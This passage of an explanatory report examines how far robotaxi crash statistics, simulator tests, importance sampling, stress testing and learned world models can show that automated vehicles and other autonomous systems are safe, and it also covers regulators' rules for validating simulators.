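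On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not say how many crashes there were. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, adds that it was unclear whether the total includes supervised rides, or testing before paid rides began. If every mile was unsupervised, the fleet must have driven about 96% of them since July. If, in addition, nobody was hurt, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, less than a tenth of the human benchmark. Supervised miles would be evidence about the software and its human monitor together, as they are when Tesla's customers supervise the software.

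### Do the comparisons match like with like?

Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, an objection that Quartz attributes to analysts. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes its maps as one more input alongside the sensors, useful in poor visibility and on complicated streets. The miles are still real driving, but they are evidence only about streets that Waymo has mapped. They also include no appreciable driving in snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too little on them. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

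Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads within each city. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. If the software takes a quiet side street while most people use the main road beside it, adjusting crash rates by area won't account for that. Some of the difference in crash rates would then come from the choice of route, which would still be a safety benefit. The comparison could also favour human drivers in some ways. For example, robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, since about 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

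Some critics think the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive (Streetsblog USA, *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo included a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Modern equipment therefore seems to explain little of the gap, though this comparison does not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

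Empty cars account for part of the fall in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. An empty car can still injure people outside it, and Waymo counts those injuries. Waymo also points out that its airbags open even when the car is empty. Crashes in which airbags opened were 95% less common than for human drivers, so empty cars can't be the main explanation.

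Waymo's cars can also request help from staff at a remote centre in unusual situations. Waymo says these staff give the car information, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with good practice. The federal crash data don't distinguish remote advice from remote driving, so outsiders can't use them to tell how much people contributed. Remote staff are unlikely to prevent a crash that is seconds away, so the software is probably mainly responsible for avoiding those. But staff may keep a car from getting into a dangerous position when its software can't interpret a situation. The record therefore shows the reliability of the software together with its support staff, pooled across many software versions.

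### Harms that crash counts miss

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a little over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV swerved to pass it and hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

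Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's published rules exclude the crash from the comparison. Waymo leaves out such crashes because police records do not list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so counting them for Waymo alone would be unfair. But the rule is neutral only if robotaxis cause these crashes no more often than people do, and robotaxis are known to stop in odd places. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Only two of the 78 crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, though, so adding them would barely change Waymo's rate.

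Other harms involve no crash. A Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes, according to a passenger. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists disruption to emergency services and traffic, and injuries to test drivers from sudden braking. Rider-only figures exclude those injuries because they cover only trips without a test driver. Waymo cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the published data incomplete.

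Crash counts can also leave out severity. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The comparison counts this as one injury crash, just as it would if the car had rolled off at once.

Nobody has a comparable count of how often human drivers block ambulances or stop on ramps, so these cases can't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers. A company could log each event and publish a rate per million miles, which would at least show whether the problem was growing.

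Critics also argue that city statistics show no benefit. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. These totals are a weak test of Waymo's effect. Waymo's figures imply that it has avoided about 500 injury crashes across the Bay Area in its history, and about a third of the human crashes in that calculation would not have been reported to the police. Changes in traffic or in how other people drive could easily hide an effect of that size.

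Waymo says its cars have spared at least 841 people from injury, counting one person for each injury crash it estimates they prevented. This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same 271 million miles. But the cars drove some of those miles empty between passengers, and some riders would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. At Waymo's published crash rates, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. If its riders would otherwise have driven, a robotaxi that drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger drives two miles for each human-driven mile it replaces, well below that limit. If they would have taken the bus, it replaces no human driving, and every mile it drives adds a small risk.

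## How well do simulated results match real ones?

Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes is one of many results that depend on how closely a simulator matches reality. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the same situation in reality. It has four main sources:

| Source | What can differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the sensors report | A simulated laser scanner returns fewer points from a pedestrian than a real one |
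| Vehicle dynamics | How the machine responds to commands | A simulated car turns more sharply than the real one on a slope |
| Behaviour of others | What people and other vehicles do | A simulated driver always makes room for a merging car, but a real one may speed up |
| Timing | When readings arrive and commands take effect | The software runs faster on a laboratory computer than in the car |

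Small errors can grow when the software and the simulator react to each other. If a brake command takes effect a tenth of a second late at 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres further before it slows. The next camera image then differs, which may change the software's next decision and, in turn, how the driver behind responds.

In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish *false confidence*, when software passes a test in simulation but would fail it in reality, from *false alarms*, when it fails in simulation but would pass in reality. False confidence can put dangerous software on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to change software that worked.

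Testers need to count missed failures separately. Suppose a car would fail in 20 of 1,000 real-world situations but passes all 1,000 in a simulator. The simulated results match the real ones in 98% of situations but miss all 20 failures.

### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran model-car experiments ranging from pure simulation to reality and found both kinds of error. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on camera images from 50 real laps, that turned each image directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

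In an easy layout, two obstacles stood on straight stretches shortly after bends. In a hard layout, one stood on a bend and another just beyond it, so the car had less time to react. The researchers also used a second room with a different floor, thinner lane markings and a busier background, none of which the network had seen in training. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

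| Test | Driving system | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy layout | Neural network | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy layout | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout | Neural network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Second room | Neural network | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
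| Second room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard layout, simulation showed problems with the neural network that did not occur in real tests, and it missed real problems with the modular system. In the second room, it missed real problems with the same neural network. Engineers therefore could not have corrected these results by assuming that the simulator always erred in the same direction.

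A simulated failure must also have the same cause as the real one for engineers to learn from it. In mixed reality, the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place as in the real world, though it left the lane at slightly different points. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, it hit a different obstacle, so its two failures there did not reproduce the real ones.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the hard layout but gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its earlier failures had come from perception. The distance between its simulated and real paths, based on their widest separation when matched from start to finish, also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

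The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled about 30% further. Its left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, while its right-turn radius was off by only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses the physical car but feeds it simulated images, removed nearly all of these errors, but the car still failed in different places from where it failed in real-world tests.

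Mixed-reality images of obstacles matched real ones more closely than simulated images did, scoring 0.93 rather than 0.21 on a common similarity scale where 1 means identical. The score was higher partly because most of each mixed image is a real photograph. The virtual obstacles were placed less accurately at a distance. For a single obstacle, the position error measured by the depth sensor rose from 3 centimetres at close range to 12 centimetres at 1.6 metres.

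These experiments involved few runs. On the hard layout, all four of the modular system's failures happened in real runs, which would occur about 4% of the time if the system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality. The car was small, lacked the suspension and weight of a full-size vehicle, and drove indoors on tracks a few metres across. A commercial simulator with more lifelike images might have matched the real results better.

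The obstacles never moved, so the study covers perception and vehicle dynamics but not the behaviour of other road users. The same workstation did the computing in every setting, which largely removed differences in timing.

### Why a realistic image can still give the wrong verdict

A simulated image that looks real to a person may still mislead driving software, because the software may depend on details that people overlook, such as the texture of the road. People still tend to judge a simulator by how real its images look. Generative AI can make simulated images more lifelike, but it can also add details that were never in the scene. Even with perfect images, a simulator may get the behavior of the brakes or the pedestrians wrong.

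How accurate a test must be also depends on how close the software comes to failing. Suppose a car must stop at least 1 metre from a pedestrian, and the simulator overestimates the distance between them by 30 centimetres. If the real car stops 5 metres away, the error doesn't affect the test result. If it stops 80 centimetres away, the simulated distance is 1.1 metres, so the car passes in simulation when it should fail.

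The pass/fail rule can also be wrong, even if the simulator is accurate. Birchler and colleagues point out that numerical safety measures do not always match people's judgement of what is safe. A car may keep the required distance from a cyclist and still frighten the cyclist into swerving.

Research on the reality gap seldom follows an error from the image to the verdict. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, from October 2026, sorts the measurements in its 235 studies into several families:

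| What the study compared | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from more than one family. Most of the others could show, for example, that simulated images had become more realistic, but not that the car then drove or crashed as it would in reality. Even studies that measured both did not necessarily show that the first caused the second. Of the 103 studies that tried only to narrow the gap, 15 did not substantively check whether they had succeeded. The survey covers peer-reviewed work since 2018, so it omits companies' unpublished comparisons.

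Comparing the paths that cars take is closer to what testers want to know, but it can mislead them. A car can follow a recorded path closely for most of a drive and still make a dangerous mistake in the one second when it doesn't. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares seven driving methods and finds no correlation between how closely a method's planned path matched a recorded one and how well the method drove in a simulator that reacted to it. Seven methods are a small sample, and both scores came from benchmarks, but earlier work had found the same problem.

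### From a simulator to full-size vehicles

A more direct check is to run the same tests in simulation and on a track, then count how often the results agree. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a full-size car and a virtual copy of a test track in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, paused and walked on. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

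The researchers ran 1,294 simulated tests, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing, and how long the pause lasted. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven cases and repeated them on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
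| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests. An unsafe run would have been hard to find by picking cases at random, and setting up the track took eight people half a day. The collision also exposed a real fault in the software, which failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

The results are less reassuring about simulated passes. Of 15 track runs that had been safe in simulation, one was unsafe, with a closest distance of 1.94 metres instead of the simulated 5.85. About 1,270 of the simulated tests were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures, more than three times as many as it found. That probably overstates the problem, since two thirds of the 15 track runs used cases close to the unsafe ones. But when nearly every simulated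 test passes, the simulator can miss more failures than it finds even if only a small share of those passes are wrong.

Timing also caused differences. The researchers simulated each of four track runs five times under identical conditions, and the five drives always differed slightly. The simulator behaved the same way every time, so the variation must have come from the driving software or its connection to the simulator. Track runs were even less repeatable. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. Because track runs vary this much, a single one cannot show whether a simulated result was right.

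Simulators have changed since the study by Fremont and colleagues, which used driving software from January 2019. Newer ones can rebuild a scene from recordings of a real drive and generate what the cameras would have seen from a slightly different position. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tested a simulator of this kind at the chip maker NVIDIA. They compared 138 real events at junctions and 75 on winding roads with simulations of the same events, using the same driving software. The simulated and real values had a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear match, for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

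Luo and colleagues use such pairs to get more out of a small number of real drives:

estimate = R + β · (S_extra − S_paired)

Here R is the average from the real drives, S_paired is the average from simulations of the same drives, and S_extra is the average from simulations of additional ones. If the simulated car gets closer to other vehicles in the additional drives than in the paired ones, the formula lowers the estimate of the real distance. The number β is larger when simulated and real results are more closely related. An error that is the same in every simulation cancels out in the subtraction.

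Combining 138 real events with 781 additional simulations estimated the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions as precisely as 807 real events alone would have. The same approach helped far less with a four-legged walking robot. The correlation between simulated and real errors in its speed was only 0.07, so the simulations hardly reduced the number of real tests needed until the researchers trained a program to translate between the two. Testers therefore have to check a simulator against real results separately for each machine and each measurement.

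The method also estimates averages, which reveal little about crashes. A car that usually keeps 10 metres from other vehicles may still occasionally hit one, and estimating how often such rare failures happen requires other techniques.

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, reports even closer agreement. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes paired tests in which the company's simulator achieved a "99.7% realism score". Urtasun, who runs Waabi, argues that realism means producing the same driving and not the same appearance. The company therefore compares the lorry's real and simulated paths in the same scenario:

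realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

This is a better test than comparing images, but a simulation can score highly and still wrongly pass or fail the software. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% over 600 metres allows an average error of 1.8 metres. If that error were sideways, the lorry would be partly in the next lane. Urtasun does not give the number of tests, and the five published examples are ordinary lane changes and merges, which are weak evidence about emergencies, where small differences matter most.

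### A satellite controller trained only in simulation

Simulated results carried over well to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the University of Würzburg used a simulator to train a neural network to turn the satellite. The network tried commands and received higher scores for pointing the satellite closer to its target. In orbit, it controlled three reaction wheels, each of which turns the satellite one way by spinning faster the other way.

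The first manoeuvre in orbit took place on 30 October 2025. The satellite came within 1 degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds. The engineers then trained the network further in the simulator to respect tighter safety limits, and tested it again in December:

| Test in orbit | Neural network within 1 degree | Standard controller within 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| The same turn, repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
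| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Comparing the network with the standard controller is unfair because the controller's designers never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees. More importantly, the network was as accurate in orbit as in the simulator, without any training on flight data.

In the repeated test, the satellite took 66 seconds on average to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. The reaction wheels had faults that the engineers had not simulated. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands after being switched on, and at low speeds it sometimes failed to respond or reported a false speed. The network compensated for these faults well enough to reach the target, but took longer.

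The 13 successful turns, like SpaceX's 13 flights in shadow mode, support only the claim that the failure rate is below 21%. The satellite also measured its accuracy with a gyroscope, because it had no star tracker to check its true direction. The results therefore show how well the network controlled the turn that the gyroscope measured, but not whether the satellite ended up pointing in the right direction.

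Djebko and colleagues were able to test the network in orbit because they had limited the harm it could do. A separate program would have switched the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees a second or exceeded other limits. The satellite could then have tumbled safely, since its solar panels produce enough power in any orientation. The program never had to switch the network off.

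Such tests are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey of spacecraft software trained by trial and error, reviews this test and one other demonstration in orbit, which used a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. The survey warns against treating simulated evidence as validation in flight.

Turning a satellite is easier to simulate than driving through traffic. For a turn about one axis, the physics is simple:

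angular acceleration = torque / moment of inertia

The engineers knew roughly how much torque the wheels could produce. They estimated the satellite's moment of inertia (how hard it is to turn) from its design. During training, they varied this value by up to 15% in either direction so that the network would tolerate errors in the estimate. The wheels also exert far more torque on the satellite than the Earth's magnetic field does. The network received a short list of numbers instead of camera images, and no other vehicle reacted to its actions.

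No comparable equation predicts whether a driver will give way. Drivers may respond differently from city to city, and differently to a robotaxi than to a human driver. Some parts of spaceflight also lack this advantage. Schiaparelli's parachute and InSight's rolling descent involved moving air, which is much harder to model than a rigid object turning in a near vacuum.

### What authorities require of a simulator

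Authorities that accept simulated results ask for evidence about the simulator as well as the software. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a model to assess the damage from a piece of foam, but earlier tests supported the model only for much smaller debris.

NASA first issued the standard in 2008 and published revision B in 2024. Under it, teams assess a simulation on eight factors, including whether the code is correct, how well the results match reality, how good the input data are and how sensitive the results are to changes in those data. In the original version, each factor was scored from 0 to 4, and the top score for matching reality required agreement with real-world data. A simulation of a new lander can hardly earn that score before the landing. The standard still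 allows such a simulation, but decision-makers must know its weaknesses.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests to show what its simulator can and cannot do and how accurately it reproduces physical tests. The manufacturer must also show that the simulator's code and data are sound, that the people using it are competent, and that it suits the vehicle's intended conditions. United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles use the same five criteria. Under these rules, simulation supplements tests on tracks and public roads but does not replace them.

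The criteria make it harder to rely on attractive images as evidence of accuracy, but they set no single limit on how often simulators may give false confidence. The manufacturer must choose suitable measures of accuracy and justify them, so the assessment depends heavily on whether the authority's experts can challenge those choices.

The UN approved a global technical regulation on automated driving in June 2026, according to a report carried by Webull. Countries must put such a regulation into national law before it binds manufacturers.

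In August, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves in at least some conditions. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists the bodies responsible. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode. It covers vehicles that may ask a person to take over and those that need no such help within their permitted conditions. The standard combines field, road and simulation tests with standardised scenarios, according to a report on Webull. According to IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary from March, assessors also examine the manufacturer's safety case, its structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

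More detailed Chinese guidance is still voluntary or unfinished. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (2025) is an industry standard for using simulation to check whether automated vehicles obey traffic law. In November 2026, a national committee opened consultation on six guidance documents. One covers testing systems that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, as the model car's neural network does. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives 10 December as the deadline for comments.

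## Can simulation measure failures too rare to meet in use?

It can take billions of miles of driving to show that automated cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. A simulator can cover that distance sooner because it can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. It can also present dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, or search for failures directly.

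### Running faster than real life

Butler and Finelli worked out how much time faster testing can save. Suppose a program receives K inputs per unit of time during a mission of length t, and the mission may fail with probability P. Each of the Kt inputs can then have a failure probability of about P/(Kt), so testers would try Kt/P inputs, on average, before seeing a failure. If each input takes time R to test,

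average test time = R · K · t / P

The table applies this formula to their requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, with a tenth of a second to test each input:

| Inputs the system receives | Average test time before one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
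| 1 a month | 16 days |

Simulation saves the most time for systems that are rarely called on, because it can skip the wait between demands. A nuclear plant's shutdown system might receive two demands a year, so it would take 2,300 years to receive the 4,600 demands that support a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If each simulated demand takes a minute, one computer can run them all in just over three days.

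A flight control program reads at least ten inputs a second, and testers can't change that. Such programs also tend to use all the computing time between inputs, so R is about 1/K. The formula then reduces to t/P, or ten billion hours, at any loop speed. Checking whether each output is correct can add more time.

More and faster computers reduce the wait in proportion. If 10,000 computers each simulated the aircraft at ten times real speed, the average wait would fall from 1.14 million years to about 11 years.

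The targets for cars are less extreme. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about 109 deaths over 10 billion miles. Waymo had simulated that distance by July 2019, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019). That is enough to estimate a death rate if the simulated miles resemble real ones.

### Making danger more common

Most runs in an ordinary simulation are uneventful. Measuring a failure probability of 10^-r to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) runs, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). A count of N failures typically varies by about √N, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. If a failure happens once in a million trips, engineers need to simulate about 100 million trips.

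*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous situations more often and then correcting for having done so. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which for n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the software fails in situation *x* and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the real probability of that situation, and q(x) is its probability in the test. Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x).

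Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the software crashes only during these cut-ins, in one of every 100. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. Engineers simulate 20,000 trips and include a sharp cut-in in half of them, so they see about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, to reach the same precision.

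The answer is only as good as the assumed frequency of cut-ins. The same 100 simulated crashes give very different results if that frequency changes:

| Assumed frequency of sharp cut-ins | Weight of each crash | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 0.00002 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 0.0002 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |

A tenfold error in the assumed frequency produces a tenfold error in the crash rate. More simulated trips would reduce the random error but leave this one unchanged.

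The method can also give a badly wrong estimate if the test includes a danger too rarely. Suppose debris lies in the road on one real trip in 1,000 and also causes a crash one time in 100. The true crash rate is then 11 in a million. If the test includes debris in only one trip in 100,000, about 99.8% of 20,000-trip tests will contain no debris crash and still give an estimate of about one in a million. In the rest, a single debris crash will have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about one in 200. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage".

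Newer methods try to find the dangerous regions automatically. Some use a surrogate, a faster approximation of the simulator, to predict where failures lie, and then run the full simulator there. Others gradually shift the sampling towards failures, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that the estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of runs, but these guarantees cover random error, not error caused by a wrong p(x).

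*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies importance sampling to language models. The method samples answers from a distribution that makes harmful ones more likely, then reweights the samples. Because a language model calculates a probability for each word it generates, engineers can compute p(x) for a given request instead of assuming it. They still have to find out how often users make that request.

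### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to search for the most likely way a system can fail. At each moment of a simulated run, the program chooses disturbances such as sensor noise, wind or another driver's movements. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The program's score depends on both, so over many runs it learns to cause failures through plausible events (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020).

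Without the emphasis on probability, the search could produce mostly crashes that no software could prevent. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and engineers learn little from repeated examples of such a crash.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that helps aircraft avoid colliding. They searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. They also compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace, looking for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and, by guiding the search with neural networks, found failures that were more likely to occur while using less computing.

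Finding a likely failure does not give the failure rate. Suppose the most likely path to a crash has a probability of one in a billion per trip. If it is the only path, the crash rate is also one in a billion. If there are 10,000 equally likely paths, the rate is one in 100,000, but the search may return the same example in both cases. The share of search runs that end in a crash doesn't give the rate either, because the program selects disturbances to cause crashes. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a search that finds no failure generally can't prove that none exists.

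Adaptive stress testing is therefore better suited to debug testing than to acceptance testing.

### The 2023 *Nature* study

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used a trained neural network to choose the dangerous situations for importance sampling. The simulated traffic was based on recordings of real drivers, and most of the vehicles around the car under test behaved like those drivers. At selected moments, one of the surrounding vehicles could make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability the network had learned.

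Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the moments that a separate measure rated as having no immediate crash risk, which were more than 99% of the total. They compared the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Simulated route | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
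|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million runs | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |

On the shortest route, the car crashed about once in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 in trained traffic. The average crash in trained traffic therefore had a weight of about 1/20,000. These figures imply that the estimate needed about 290 crashes in trained traffic, compared with 30 in ordinary traffic. It needed more in trained traffic because the crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavy ones can dominate the estimate and make it less precise.

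Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs in ordinary traffic as a check, and the weighted results matched those runs on crash rates, types and severity. An alternative training method underestimated the crash rate. In that method, the network collected its own training data as it learned, so a network that overlooked a dangerous manoeuvre might never try it. The researchers avoided this by using a fixed rule that kept trying dangerous manoeuvres to collect the data.

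They then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests. These reductions of more than 100,000 times came from a simplified traffic model, which they used to keep the number of track tests manageable. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not show whether its sensors would have detected them.

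The track tests show that the method works with a real car's steering, brakes and planning software. They do not confirm the estimated crash rates, since nobody drove the millions of ordinary laps needed for comparison. Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that on average they match the results from simulated ordinary traffic. If that traffic has too few sharp cut-ins, their method and the ordinary simulation will give the same wrong answer.

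### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers usually write the rules of a simulator, though they may fit those rules to data. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after an action. Developers can use one for in-the-loop testing by having it generate the camera images that follow each of the driving software's decisions.

Some recent results are encouraging. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a test of six versions of driving software from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars. The versions ranked in the same order in the world model as in tests with real vehicles, both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations between simulated and real results had absolute values of 0.88 and 0.84. But with only six versions, a measured correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.24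 to 0.99.

A correct ranking helps a company choose between versions, but it does not measure how often any of them fails. A simulator that reproduced only a tenth of each version's failures would still rank the versions correctly.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares the plans that driving software made from real images with those it made from simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decisions to go or stop matched 99% of the time. This is close agreement for ordinary driving, but the software made a new plan every 0.53 seconds in simulation, so a 1% disagreement would change about one decision a minute. Most of these changes would be harmless, but they could easily outnumber the failures that engineers want to measure.

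Rare failures are especially difficult for world models because the recordings come mostly from people driving normally. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software under test may take actions that those drivers rarely took, and that nobody has checked the model's predictions for those actions. Importance sampling makes this problem worse by concentrating the test on unusual situations.

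Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona. Vista produced more realistic video by the usual measure, but carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of cases, compared with 54% for Epona. The average distance between the commanded path and the generated one stayed within half a lane for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 24 metres in the first time and 48 in the second, so a test of a longer manoeuvre would depend on unreliable predictions.

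World models for robots have similar trouble simulating failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven of them on tasks such as picking up clothes. In one example, the robot grasped a cloth and dropped it, but the world model showed the robot reaching for the basket instead. An engineer relying on the model would try to fix the robot's choice of target when the problem was its grip.

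The researchers also moved, turned or resized objects slightly, choosing changes that sharply lowered the robot's success rate in a conventional simulator. In one set of tasks, the world models predicted too small a drop in 95.2% of cases. The study tested robot arms, not cars, and compared the world models with another simulator. But a driving simulator with the same weakness would underestimate the crash rate, because it would miss the small changes that turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash.

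Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model's results should count as safety evidence only after developers have shown that the results match real outcomes, within stated limits. For rare crashes, developers will have few real outcomes to compare with the model's results.

### Do ten billion simulated miles prove that a car is safe?

In October 2026 Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, objected to companies using simulated mileage as proof of safety. Xiao (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), reports that he rejected an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He said companies must relate simulated miles to real driving and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle setup. They also need a theory of coverage to show that their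 tests include all the dangerous situations.

Sifakis advises a Chinese company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet to 100,000 by 2030, and he prefers China's system of rules and compliance tests to American companies' own disclosures. He therefore has a stake in the commercial side of the debate, but his technical argument does not depend on that stake.

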